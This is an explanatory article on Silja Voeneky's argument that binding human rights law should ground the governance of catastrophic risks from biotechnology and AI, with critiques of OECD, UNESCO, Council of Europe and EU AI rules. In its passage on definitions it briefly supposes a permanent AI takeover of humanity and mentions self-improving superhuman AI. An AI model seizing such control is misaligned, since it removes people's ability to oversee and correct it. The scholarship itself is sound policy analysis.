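# Silja Voeneky on human rights and the legitimate governance of catastrophic technology risks

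## Who is Silja Voeneky, and what problem does this work address?

Silja Voeneky (Vöneky in German) is a professor of international law at the University of Freiburg in Germany. Much of her work on technology is about what would make rules legitimate for inventions that could kill very many people, or everyone. She argues that these rules must be based on human rights that already legally bind states. She set out this argument in a 2018 book chapter on catastrophic risks from science and technology, including engineered viruses and artificial intelligence (AI). In later texts, she applies it to AI and proposes that companies be required to deposit money against the damage a high-risk AI product might do before they can sell it.

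### From ethics committees to bird flu

Voeneky came to the subject through bioethics. In 2005 the Max Planck Society, a network of German research institutes, put her in charge of an independent research group in Heidelberg. According to the University of Freiburg's *Lebenslauf*, a German account of her career, the group compared how legal systems handle the legal and ethical questions raised by rapid advances in biotechnology and biomedicine. Its name translates roughly as "the legitimation of ethical decisions in law". The concern behind the name is that governments often hand hard moral questions about medicine to ethics committees, whose unelected members can influence the law. Voeneky wrote a 699-page book about this, with a subtitle on the foundations and limits of democratic legitimation for ethics bodies. It was published in 2010, the year her chair began, according to the University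 of Freiburg's *Curriculum Vitae*. Her present research on AI regulation builds on the Max Planck group's work, according to the University of Freiburg's *Department of Public International Law, Comparative Law and Ethics of Law*.

Voeneky also served on the German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the federal government. She was a member for four years, until 2016, and headed its working group on biosecurity. The group's main task arose from a dispute over bird flu research. In 2012 two teams, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, produced variants of the H5N1 virus that could pass through the air between ferrets. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it often kills those it does infect. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus might escape from a laboratory, or that terrorists might use the published methods.

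The German Ethics Council's *Biosecurity* (2014) recounts how uncertain the response was. An American advisory board first wanted important methods and data left out of the published papers. The World Health Organization then favoured full publication, with misgivings, and the board changed its mind and accepted revised versions. Influenza researchers meanwhile suspended this kind of work for a year. The German government asked the Council whether the country's laws and the scientists' own codes of conduct were adequate for such cases.

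To answer, the Council separated two things that German covers with a single word: biosafety, which is protection against accidents such as a laboratory leak, and biosecurity, which is protection against misuse. The hard cases for biosecurity are "dual use research of concern", legitimate work whose results others could directly misapply to cause serious harm, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread more easily. The Council guessed that Germany saw fewer than ten such projects a year, but it had little evidence, since it extrapolated from ten projects that the American health institutes had identified in their own portfolio. If the guess is even roughly right, very few experiments posed the problem, but the possible harm was enormous, a pattern that returns in Voeneky's work on AI.

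The German Ethics Council (2014) did not think codes of conduct were enough. In May 2014 it presented five recommendations, including legislation that would define this research in law, set up an expert commission and require scientists to consult it before they began. The commission would assess whether the expected benefits justified the risks, and funding would depend on its approval. Some members wanted to go further and give a federal agency the power of approval. Otherwise, a scientist who did not need such funding would have had to consult the commission but apparently could have ignored its advice.

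Not everyone wanted a law, and the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, noted that the public expected researchers to develop their own principles and mechanisms. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018), an article in a medical ethics journal, describes the Council's plan and the academy's as partly competing, and argues that self-governance by the profession is not enough. Voeneky has worked within both models. She sat on the academy's commission on research ethics from 2014 to 2021 and chairs Freiburg's own committee for dual use research.

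### From biology to AI

Voeneky's focus widened in 2015. The University of Freiburg's *Publikationen Prof. Dr. Silja Vöneky* lists a long article from that year on bioterrorism, and its title refers to containing "existential risks" from the life sciences while respecting the freedom of science. She was a fellow of the Human Rights Program at Harvard Law School in 2015–2016. The school hosted an interdisciplinary symposium in May 2016, and Voeneky and the law professor Gerald Neuman edited the papers from it into a collection published in 2018.

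Voeneky and Neuman's introduction to *Human Rights, Democracy, and Legitimacy in a World of Disorder* lists the technologies covered in Voeneky's own chapter: "gain-of-function" studies, which, like the bird flu work, give a pathogen new abilities; gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would; climate engineering; and the development of AI. These have little in common technically, but Voeneky groups them because in each case the probability of disaster is low or unknown and the possible harm is extreme.

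AI moved to the centre of her work from 2018, when she became a fellow of a Freiburg research group called "Responsible AI", with a neurologist, a philosopher and a roboticist. Schmidt and Vöneky (2021), in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien*, still draw on biology when they list the ways an AI product can do damage. Outsiders may misuse it, which is the dual use problem again. It may cause unforeseen harm while doing the job its makers intended, which they call "off-target effects", a term from gene editing, where the editing tool can alter the wrong stretch of DNA. Harm may also come from malfunctions, bad input data or programming errors. Citing the 2018 chapter, they class AI that exceeds human intelligence as a scenario of low probability and catastrophic impact that states should not ignore.

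In its work on viruses, the Ethics Council dealt mostly with scientists, whom a state can influence through research funding and laboratory rules. But Schmidt and Vöneky point out that companies drive the development of AI. On their account, human rights law places no direct obligations on companies, so any protection has to come from states that regulate them.

### The gap in the debate

By 2018 much had already been written on how to govern technologies that might cause a catastrophe. In the abstract of *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) complains that this debate had "left aside" the existing human rights framework as a possible foundation. Her complaint is specific to human rights law. Lawyers had already written about these risks, and a later paper of hers cites a 2013 article by Grant Wilson on reducing them through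 international law. The 2014 biosecurity report, which she co-wrote, supports her complaint to some extent, since only about two of the roughly 27 pages in its chapter on the legal framework cover European and international human rights guarantees.

The abstract also gives a reason why the omission matters. Some scientists had argued that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants". If that were true, there would be no agreed standard for judging rules on dangerous technologies. Voeneky replies that binding human rights would undermine this claim if they can support such rules. States have already agreed in human rights treaties on part of what they want, such as protecting people's lives. Using such general commitments to settle a dispute about a particular experiment or AI system is harder, and the existence of the treaties does not show that it can be done.

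The chapter leaves out asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers. Voeneky gives two reasons for concentrating on risks from scientific and technical progress: humans create these risks and so are fully responsible if the damage occurs, and the risks threaten all or most human beings. Only the first reason distinguishes them from natural risks, since a large enough asteroid would threaten everyone too. Still, the distinction seems sensible, because a rule can address the decision to run an experiment or release a product beforehand. A volcanic eruption involves no such decision, although a government might still have duties to prepare for one.

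Schmidt and Vöneky apply the same idea to AI, saying that humans are responsible because people program the algorithms. That wording fits older software better than systems that learn from data, which they also mean to cover. Human responsibility is easier to defend if it rests on the decision to build and sell the system.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Voeneky defines her terms most clearly in the 2022 English version of her chapter with Schmidt, a mathematician. They define a risk as an unwanted event that may or may not occur, deliberately including events whose probability nobody can quantify. International law has no agreed definition of risk, and lawyers disagree on how a risk differs from a threat, a danger or a hazard.

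For Voeneky, a global catastrophic risk is a possible future event that could kill a large number of people or destroy a major part of the earth, and an existential risk is one that could cause human extinction. Philosophers often use "existential risk" more broadly, to include events that would leave people alive but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Under this broader usage, a permanent takeover by AI systems that kept humans alive would be an existential catastrophe, but it falls outside Voeneky's definition.

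The threshold for a global catastrophe has also fallen. In the abstract of the 2018 chapter, Voeneky writes of risks to all human beings or "a majority of human beings on earth", whereas the 2022 chapter has only "a large number". With about eight billion people alive, a majority means more than four billion deaths. A pandemic that killed 300 million people would be worse than any in recorded history, yet it would fall far short of the 2018 threshold while plainly meeting the 2022 one. The later wording covers far more of the disasters that governments might realistically plan for, but it is vague about where "large" begins.

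### Treaties, custom, soft law and legitimacy

In *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, Burri describes what he calls the conventional picture, in which international law comes from the treaties that states conclude and the customs they observe. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Customary international law grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind a state that never signed anything. This matters to Voeneky because some human rights belong to customary law. Schmidt and Vöneky say that every state has a duty to protect those rights, whatever its constitution provides and whichever treaties it has joined.

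Soft law is guidance that states or international organisations agree on without making it legally binding, such as the recommendation on AI that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019. Voeneky does not apply the term to codes of conduct that companies write for themselves, because companies have no power to make international law.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is the treaty that comes up most often in this work. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in 1966, and it took effect ten years later. It binds more than 170 states, including the United States, and protects the right to life and freedom of thought and expression. Voeneky and Neuman distinguish human rights as ethical ideas, which don't depend on a treaty, from human rights as legal obligations. Voeneky's argument relies on the legal obligations.

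"Legitimacy" also has two meanings. A rule is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it, and in the normative sense if acceptance would be justified. If a town accepts a laboratory's work on a pandemic virus because nobody has told the residents what could go wrong, their acceptance does little to justify the arrangement. Voeneky uses the normative sense throughout. In her view, a rule needs reasons that hold independently of the law, so legal status alone does not make it legitimate.

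Neuman, her co-editor, argues in his chapter of the 2018 book that only a thin set of very basic human rights norms works in practice as a condition for the international system to treat a government as fully legitimate. He is using "legitimate" to describe what states accept, and he is writing about governments, so his finding does not contradict a normative claim about rules for technology. But he also thinks the main human rights treaties are too detailed and ambitious to serve as the standard of international legitimacy. Anyone who wants to measure rules for AI against those treaties will therefore have to say which parts of them matter.

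### The main texts

These are the writings in which the argument develops:

- 2014: the German Ethics Council's biosecurity report, with Voeneky as co-author, calls for binding rules on biological research that others could misuse.
- 2015: the article on bioterrorism places that research among existential risks.
- 2018: "Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks" makes the general case for human rights as a basis for governing such risks.
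- 2020: "Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence" applies the case to AI and asks for a new international declaration.
- 2022: *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which Voeneky co-edited, contains the deposit proposal. The German version by Schmidt and Vöneky had appeared the year before.
- 2025: Voeneky (2025), in *Key Elements of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, expands the 2020 paper from about a dozen pages to 55. The new subtitle adds the European Union's AI Act and the need for adaptive international regulation.

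## Why should human rights be the basis for governing catastrophic risks?

In her 2020 paper on AI, Voeneky argues for human rights in almost the same steps as in her 2018 chapter. She starts by requiring that a rule have a justification besides its legal status.

### The argument

Voeneky argues that international rules should also fit existing international law, so far as that law reflects justified values. The qualification matters because states have used treaties to do indefensible things, such as dividing up other people's territory, and a new rule is no better for being consistent with those treaties. Someone therefore has to judge which parts of the law are morally sound.

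Voeneky asks which ethical theory suits the problem of governing catastrophic risks, without trying to settle which is best overall. She compares deontological theories with utilitarianism. In a deontological theory, at least some acts are right or wrong because of the kind of act they are, and she counts human rights as an approach of this kind. Under utilitarianism, people should do whatever will most probably bring the greatest benefit, judging by the evidence they have. Voeneky thinks both have what the philosopher Hilary Putnam called "rational acceptability". Putnam's tests for this include coherence, consistency and relevance, but he held that the tests themselves rest on our values, so nobody can apply them from a neutral position.

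This means she doesn't have to refute utilitarianism, but her argument depends heavily on what "suits" means. A utilitarian would say that the theory best suited to catastrophic risks is the one that leads to the fewest catastrophes. Voeneky's own reasons are mostly legal and political.

One reason is that human rights are already law in most of the world, which matters for technologies whose effects cross borders. Institutions also exist to apply them. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against a state. Enforcement under the ICCPR is weaker, because the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors that treaty, can find a violation but cannot force a state to remedy it.

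Human rights also include freedom of research, so they apply when a state restricts research. The ICCPR doesn't mention this freedom, so Voeneky derives it from freedom of thought and expression. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects it explicitly. A state may limit it to protect life, health or privacy, or to prevent discrimination, as long as the limit is proportionate.

Human rights include a duty to protect, so the state must sometimes act. Governments have wide discretion over how they protect people, but they may not choose measures that don't work. People also have a right to take part in decisions that affect them. Voeneky leaves the details of this right open. They are hard to settle for catastrophic risks, because an experiment that could start a pandemic affects everyone on earth, and no existing procedure gives everyone a say.

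None of this makes human rights sufficient on their own. In the abstract of the 2018 chapter, Voeneky asks only whether they are "important pillars" of a regime with several layers.

### Why utilitarianism comes second

Voeneky accepts other ethical approaches as long as they are compatible with human rights. She rejects utilitarianism as the primary standard because, in many cases, nobody can quantify the risks and benefits. For example, nobody knows how likely criminals are to misuse an AI system, or what benefits will come from basic research, which is often a necessary step towards discoveries that nobody has yet imagined.

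But Voeneky also wants states to weigh risks against benefits when they interpret human rights. On her account, how far a state may restrict research depends on the probability and severity of the harm. A utilitarian needs the same two quantities, so if nobody can estimate them, proportionality is hard to apply for the same reason utilitarianism is.

Unknown probabilities are probably a slightly smaller problem for a human rights approach than for utilitarianism. Officials can apply a proportionality test with rough descriptions such as "unlikely but catastrophic", and some of their questions need no probability, such as whether scientists could answer the same question with a safer method. But a utilitarian can also use rough estimates and look for safer methods.

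The law professor Cass Sunstein faced a similar problem with his principle for catastrophic harm, which *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) discusses. Under this principle, regulators should pay special attention to catastrophic worst cases even when they cannot judge how probable these are. Sunstein admitted that the principle was "lamentably vague" about how much evidence should trigger it and how much costs should matter. A proportionality test has the same gaps when the probability is unknown.

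Cremer and Kemp (2021) give better reasons for not starting with utilitarianism. In *Democratising Risk*, they object to tying the study of human extinction to a moral view that few people hold. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs. They accept that this doesn't show the view to be false, but argue that relying on it exclusively is risky and undemocratic when the subject affects everyone. Human rights treaties have a better claim to be common ground, although governments signed them, not populations.

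Cremer and Kemp also worry that people will use the prospect of catastrophe to justify dangerous actions. If enough future lives are at stake, an expected-value calculation can appear to support almost any measure, including surveillance of every laboratory and home. A proportionality test applies to preventive measures as well as to the research, which seems a stronger argument for Voeneky's approach than the lack of numbers.

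### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory wants to run an experiment that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by 10,000, or 800,000. Suppose the experiment is also expected to save one million lives by leading to a vaccine.

If only living people are counted, the expected value favours the experiment, because on average it saves 200,000 more lives than are lost. Expected deaths would exceed the lives saved only if the risk rose above 1 in 8,000.

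The result changes greatly if the calculation includes people not yet born. Cremer and Kemp report a low-range estimate of 10^16 future people (ten thousand trillion) if humanity stays on Earth. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of a trillion lives, compared with a gain of one million. On these figures, the experiment would be wrong unless its risk fell below 1 in 10 billion. The calculation is crude because it ignores the vaccine's possible benefits to later generations, but the difference between the expected loss and the gain is very large.

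Under a proportionality test, the state would first ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, and protecting life clearly qualifies. It would then ask whether a restriction milder than a ban would be enough. If better containment cut the risk to 1 in a million without losing the vaccine, expected deaths would fall to 8,000, and the state should require that containment. A utilitarian who considered this option would agree that the state should require it.

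The decision is harder when the experiment has no safer version. The right to life then counts both for and against a ban, because a ban would also lead to deaths. The Human Rights Committee's 2018 interpretation of the right to life, *General comment No. 36*, includes life-threatening diseases such as malaria among the conditions that states should address. Many officials would probably still forbid the experiment, since the harm would be total and irreversible and hardly anyone exposed to it has agreed. But the test doesn't require a ban, and a reasonable panel could allow the experiment.

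Judging one project at a time is also dangerous. If governments approved a thousand experiments like this one, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would kill everyone would be about 9.5 per cent.

### From harming people to putting them at risk

A right not to be killed is harder to apply to dangerous research than to a killing, because most such research kills nobody and only makes deaths more likely. To cover this risk, Voeneky relies on Robert Nozick, an American philosopher known for a strict theory of individual rights. She credits him with showing that a duty not to harm people can be extended to a duty not to increase their risk of harm.

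Taken literally, this forbids far too much, since every car journey slightly increases somebody's risk. If small risks are acceptable, someone has to say how small, and the idea of a right doesn't supply a figure. To address this difficulty, Nozick considered allowing some risky acts if the people who perform them compensate those they harm. That may work for car accidents, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

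A defender of Voeneky's framework can reply that the duty is not absolute. Increasing someone's risk needs a justification, and driving has one, because the risk to each person is low, most people benefit and traffic law reduces the danger. This is plausible, but it means that whether a risk is justified again depends mostly on its probability and severity. Nozick's extension adds that the laboratory owes a justification to each person it endangers, even if the total benefits of its work outweigh the harms.

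Another problem is that a right held by each person separately doesn't obviously account for the difference when everyone dies together. In the illustration, everyone faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, slightly lower than an American's annual chance of dying on the road. That risk might be tolerable from one person's point of view, but the experiment is catastrophic because it would kill everyone at once.

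### People who have not been born yet

Voeneky concedes that human rights law protects individuals and does not aim to protect humanity, but she replies that humanity consists of individuals. She adds that people born today in many countries can expect to live more than 70 years, so a state's duties towards them should be understood to cover about 70 years.

This works well for the risks she has in mind. An engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in 2050 would kill billions of people who are alive now and already have rights. The 70-year period also moves forward as more children are born. But a decision made today might cause harm in 120 years, and it could be too late to reverse the decision by the time that harm falls within the period.

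The reply also gives no special weight to extinction. For people alive today, an event that kills 99 per cent of them is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, but only the second ends the human future. Many philosophers who work on existential risk think this difference matters more than anything else. In the illustration, Voeneky's approach counts the 8 billion people alive today and leaves out the 10^16 who could live in the future. Whether that is a defect depends on whether a 1 in a billion risk of extinction should outweigh a million lives.

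According to the editorial in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), Christoph Herrler argues that we have an obligation to ensure that future generations can exercise their human rights as fully as possible. But he presents this as a moral obligation, and Voeneky's argument requires a legal one.

Recent climate rulings partly support Voeneky's argument. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by failing to put adequate climate rules in place. The court said that states' legal obligations under the European Convention extend to people alive today, though it recognised that later generations would bear a heavier burden. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take measures to protect the climate system in order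 to ensure human rights. It treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting the law.

Both rulings support the idea that human rights can require a government to act against a slow, worldwide danger. They are also fairly close to Voeneky's position, because neither rests mainly on the rights of people who don't exist yet. Applying them to AI would be harder, since the scientific evidence on its risks is much less settled than the evidence on climate change.

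### The American objection

Much of Voeneky's argument depends on states having a duty to protect people from private parties, because companies build most advanced AI. The United States, home to many of those companies, told the Human Rights Committee in October 2017 that the ICCPR's article on the right to life imposes no such duty.

The Committee was not persuaded. A year later it stated in its general comment that states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private persons and entities. A state may violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The duty to protect people against private actors was not new. The International Commission of Jurists (ICJ 2015), an organisation of lawyers and judges, had quoted an earlier general comment under which states fully meet their obligations only if they also protect people against acts by private persons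 or entities.

The 2018 comment also covers harm abroad. If a company's activities in one country have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life of people elsewhere, the Human Rights Committee expects the company's home state to regulate those activities. For AI, this would give the American government duties towards people all over the world. These duties cover only reasonably foreseeable threats and don't require measures that would impose a disproportionate burden on the state.

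There is a precedent for applying the right to life to a technology before it causes harm. In a 1984 statement reproduced by LCNP, a lawyers' group that works on nuclear disarmament, the UN Human Rights Committee counted even designing and testing nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life. The statement has not led the nuclear powers to give up their weapons.

General comments carry weight with courts and lawyers, but they are not binding. Voeneky acknowledges the American position, which weakens the claim that human rights express what states have already agreed to. The United States agreed to protect the right to life by law, but it did not accept the interpretation that matters most for AI companies. Congress could still regulate those companies, but human rights law would be a reason that the government itself disputes.

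### Are treaties the right place to start?

In Neuman's view, a government's international legitimacy depends on only a thin set of rights. This suggests which of the rights Voeneky relies on provide the firmest basis for governing catastrophic risks. As Voeneky and Neuman summarize it in their introduction, the set includes norms that no state may set aside by agreement. The ban on arbitrary killing is a good candidate for inclusion, but privacy and freedom of research are much weaker candidates. States may therefore agree that they must prevent mass death and still disagree about how much research they may restrict to do so.

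Fisher and Sandberg complain more generally that most schemes for governing catastrophic risks start with a favoured system and try to apply it to the world, instead of first asking what system the world needs. They mention the "primacy of human rights", citing Voeneky, as one of several models, but it is not among the proposals they score.

Voeneky does ask which ethical approach suits the problem, so the charge isn't entirely fair. But most of her reasons would apply equally well to policing or housing, and have little to do with what is unusual about catastrophic risks. Fisher and Sandberg argue that these risks are unusual because they arise in complex networks, where a small change can spread quickly and without warning. Their five conditions for governing such networks include fast, flexible decisions, constant monitoring and preparation for failure.

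Human rights law is slow by comparison. A case can take years, and by then a new AI system may be obsolete or have caused harm. The two approaches are compatible if human rights determine what a regulator must protect and some faster process determines how to protect it. Voeneky needs such a process, and she later tried to provide one by proposing rules that experts regularly revise.

### If superhuman AI is no longer a remote possibility

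In 2020, Voeneky thought it uncertain whether AI that exceeds human intelligence would arrive within our lifetimes. She took seriously the possibility of an AI system repeatedly and rapidly improving itself, and wanted states to regulate even this low-probability case proportionately.

Some experts would no longer call the probability low. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make current AI possible, said in late 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within three decades. By 2026 warnings from leading researchers had become more urgent. These are personal judgements, and other researchers reject them, but they imply a risk far higher than 1 in 10,000.

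At a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people alive is 800 million. If milder measures would not reduce the risk enough, stricter ones become proportionate, possibly including a temporary halt to the most dangerous work. It is also much easier to argue that the threat is reasonably foreseeable. A government that could previously treat superhuman AI as too speculative would then have a duty to take effective action.

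The choice between ethical theories would also matter less. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the experiment was justified if only living people were counted, but not if future people were included. At 1 in 10, it would be unjustified either way unless it could be expected to save more than 800 million lives, and a proportionality test would very probably give the same result. People would then mainly dispute whether the 10 per cent estimate is right, and human rights law has no special method for deciding which experts to believe.

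## Do existing AI rules meet Voeneky's standard?

Voeneky judges rules by their procedural and substantive legitimacy. A rule has procedural legitimacy if its makers followed a justifiable procedure, and substantive legitimacy if its content is justifiable, which mainly means that it is consistent with binding human rights. In 2020 she found serious gaps in the rules that applied to AI. Rules adopted since then do more to protect human rights, but only the European Union's AI Act deals with catastrophic risk in any detail.

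### Rules for particular sectors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gets the most favorable assessment in the 2020 survey. It is not specific to AI, but it matters here because AI systems often need large amounts of personal data. It also gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. Voeneky considers its content legitimate because it is consistent with the human rights that bind the EU, and because courts can review it. However, she sees a gap in the protection of "brain data", data about the structure and function of a person's brain, which some consumer devices may collect. The regulation also relaxes consent requirements for scientific research, and she doubts that private companies should benefit from this when they use brain data.

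The EU checks medical devices less strictly than medicines. A new medicine needs a permit, whereas certain devices in the highest risk class go through only a consultation procedure before they reach the market. Voeneky objects that a brain-stimulating device may be as dangerous as a drug. The device rules cover such products even if companies sell them to consumers with no medical purpose, which makes the lighter check harder to defend. Her principle that equal risks call for equal checks is convincing, but it doesn't settle which procedure is right.

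Germany changed its road traffic law in 2017 to allow highly and fully automated driving functions if people use them for their "intended purpose", which the carmaker defines. For Voeneky, this makes the law too vague, because people must be able to understand the rules that govern them. The carmaker's freedom is limited, since the vehicle must also meet technical requirements. The EU later took the same approach in its AI Act, which lets the provider of a system specify its intended purpose.

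The regulation of autonomous weapons is the clearest failure in the survey. Government experts have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017, but by 2019 they had agreed only on non-binding principles. Austria wanted a ban, Russia and the United States stressed the weapons' advantages, and Germany and France preferred a non-binding code. Russia proposed that either a human operator or an "upper-level control system" should be able to intervene, but Voeneky points out that the control system might itself be an AI.

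Voeneky argues that existing law fills part of the gap. A state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, so by analogy it should be responsible for what autonomous weapons do in their place. A commander who knows that a weapon kills unlawfully and still orders its use might be guilty of a war crime. Customary law also prohibits weapons so unreliable that they cause unnecessary suffering, though in practice each state would usually be the first to judge its own weapons.

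### Political will and the comparison with biotechnology

Voeneky concludes that regulation of a fast-moving technology depends first of all on whether governments want it, and she rejects the common assumption that law must lag behind. Her best evidence is a set of international vehicle regulations, which states amended in 2017 and 2018 to cover automated steering and braking. She writes that states can agree on new norms very quickly when interests in regulating are strong.

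The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the vehicle rules helped companies sell something new and industry had reason to want them. Rules that would block a profitable product or a useful weapon have powerful opponents. Legislators can also fall behind even when they are willing to regulate. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations.

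Voeneky also concludes that AI lacks the kind of treaties that biotechnology has. In 2020 there was no general treaty on AI. In biotechnology, states have banned biological weapons, and the Cartagena Protocol regulates genetically modified organisms. More than 170 states have joined that protocol, although the United States has not. A further protocol covers liability for damage from these organisms.

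But biotechnology is not an especially encouraging model. Voeneky herself notes that the biological weapons treaty doesn't limit research done for peaceful purposes, even if others could misuse the results. The treaty would not have settled the dispute over the bird flu experiments. The liability protocol that states adopted in 2010 took more than seven years to enter into force.

### The OECD's principles

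By the time of Voeneky's paper, 43 states had accepted the 2019 recommendation on AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The 43 included the United States and some states outside the OECD. The recommendation contains five principles for "AI actors", the people and organisations that play an active part in an AI system's life cycle. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability.

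Voeneky sees some merit in the OECD's AI principles. The OECD's experts needed only about a year to write down what many governments already agreed on, and the principles can influence how states behave even though they aren't binding.

On procedure, Voeneky argues that the AI experts' advice is not fully independent, since many such experts work for AI companies or have close ties to them. The group of 50 that helped draft the principles included people from IBM, Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind, and it was not entirely clear how the OECD decided who could take part.

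She proposes three separate groups: one of independent experts with no financial links to companies, one of company experts, and one of people from civil society and non-governmental organisations. Governments would compare the three sets of recommendations, discuss the differences, and choose or combine the most convincing ones.

This would make disagreements easier to see. For example, if only the company group opposed outside testing, a government would know where the opposition came from, whereas a joint committee might settle on vague wording. But the independent experts would often need information that only companies have, and the governments making the final choice have interests of their own. The proposal also gives the general public no direct part, although Voeneky says people have a right to participate in decisions that affect them.

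Voeneky's first substantive objection is to the OECD's wording, which asks for safeguards that are "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". This is especially weak for advanced AI, because if nobody yet knows how to control a system reliably, a company could argue that the state of the art requires very little. On bias, the OECD recommends a systematic approach to managing risks, which Voeneky considers too low a standard of care for one of AI's main problems.

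The principle of accountability has a similar weakness. Voeneky traces the word to counting and reckoning, and takes its core meaning to be a duty to report on one's actions. On this reading, a company must explain how it tries to make its system work properly, but it is not legally required to succeed or liable if it fails.

Voeneky objects most strongly to how little the OECD asks of governments. It advises them to invest in AI research, build up digital infrastructure, create favourable policies, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally, but it does not stress their duty to protect human rights. She fears that moving the focus from states to companies could undermine this duty. That seems unlikely in law, since a non-binding recommendation cannot cancel a treaty obligation. The worry is more reasonable as a political one, because a government could cite the OECD's principles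 as evidence that it had already acted.

### A declaration on AI and human rights

Voeneky responds by proposing more soft law, in the form of a declaration on "AI Ethics and Human Rights" that states would negotiate at the United Nations or UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture. Her model is UNESCO's 2005 declaration on bioethics and human rights. The new declaration would identify the kinds of AI research and use that seriously endanger core human rights, and set rules for particular sectors, such as protection for brain data. It would also include principles like fairness and transparency, as long as they have a meaningful core and help to specify human rights.

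Voeneky doesn't want new rights. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, had proposed a right of digital self-determination. She objects that companies might also claim such a right and use it to exploit data at the expense of individuals.

The paper contains two other standards that a declaration could use. The first is that humans should keep the final decision where human rights are at serious risk, so that a judge decides a defendant's fate and a soldier decides whether to use lethal force. The second is that an AI system should be at least as good as the human expert who normally does the job. Neither standard alone would make superhuman AI safe. Such a system could easily outperform the expert and still be unsafe, and the person nominally making the final decision might be unable to judge its advice.

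A non-binding declaration could improve on the OECD's principles by including more countries and describing states' duties in more detail, but it would not create liability. Voeneky accepts that it would not solve every problem, and says that preventive regulation with incentives for companies is also urgently needed.

UNESCO adopted something close to her proposal in November 2021, when its 193 member states approved the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. They had commissioned it in 2019, before her paper appeared, so the paper cannot have prompted it. The Recommendation is based on human rights and addresses governments directly. It opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and says that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Under UNESCO's rules, governments must submit a recommendation to their national authorities and report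 on what they have done, which they need not do for a declaration.

UNESCO followed its 2021 Recommendation on AI with a 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which covers neural data. Together the two texts meet much of Voeneky's demand for a declaration. But neither is binding, and the AI Recommendation has no specific rules on human extinction or superhuman AI. The United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted the AI Recommendation. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

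The OECD revised its AI principles in May 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This addition is relevant to catastrophic risk, but the principles remain non-binding and create no liability.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the treaty that was missing in 2020. Woll (2025), in *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*, traces the project to a conference in Helsinki in February 2019. A committee then studied whether a legal framework was needed. It included representatives of all member states, observers from other states and international organisations, academics, and businesspeople.

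The committee began with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law instead of an abstract definition of the technology. Voeneky had also recommended classifying AI by its possible effects on rights, rather than starting from the distinction between narrow and general AI.

The treaty requires states to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with their obligations to protect human rights. States must provide remedies for violations and consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium. They must also seek public discussion of important questions about AI, where appropriate. In these respects the treaty is closer to Voeneky's standard than the OECD's principles are.

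The treaty's main weakness is that each state can choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private actors, including companies, or to deal with the risks they create in another way. A government that disputes its duty to protect people from private parties, as the United States does, therefore has considerable leeway. The treaty also excludes national defence, so it doesn't fill the gap on autonomous weapons.

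According to Woll, the EU and 14 states had signed the treaty by 2025, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Signing does not make a state a party. The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. It relies on cooperation and political accountability and has no binding sanctions.

It is also mainly a treaty about rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no special rules for catastrophic risks. After it opened for signature, Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025) argued in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* that the world still needed a comprehensive framework under international law.

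### The EU AI Act

Burri finds that international law played only a marginal role in the Commission's proposal for the EU's AI Act, and that general ethical norms passed directly into the proposal. So soft principles of the kind Voeneky criticised can have more influence than their wording suggests.

Schmidt and Voeneky criticised the Commission's draft in 2022. Their main objection was that a company could sell a high-risk AI system without a permit. It would need only a "conformity assessment", a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, which it could often do itself. The Commission had argued that AI was developing quickly and that expertise in auditing it was still scarce. Schmidt and Voeneky doubted that this justified weaker checks than the EU requires for drugs and vaccines.

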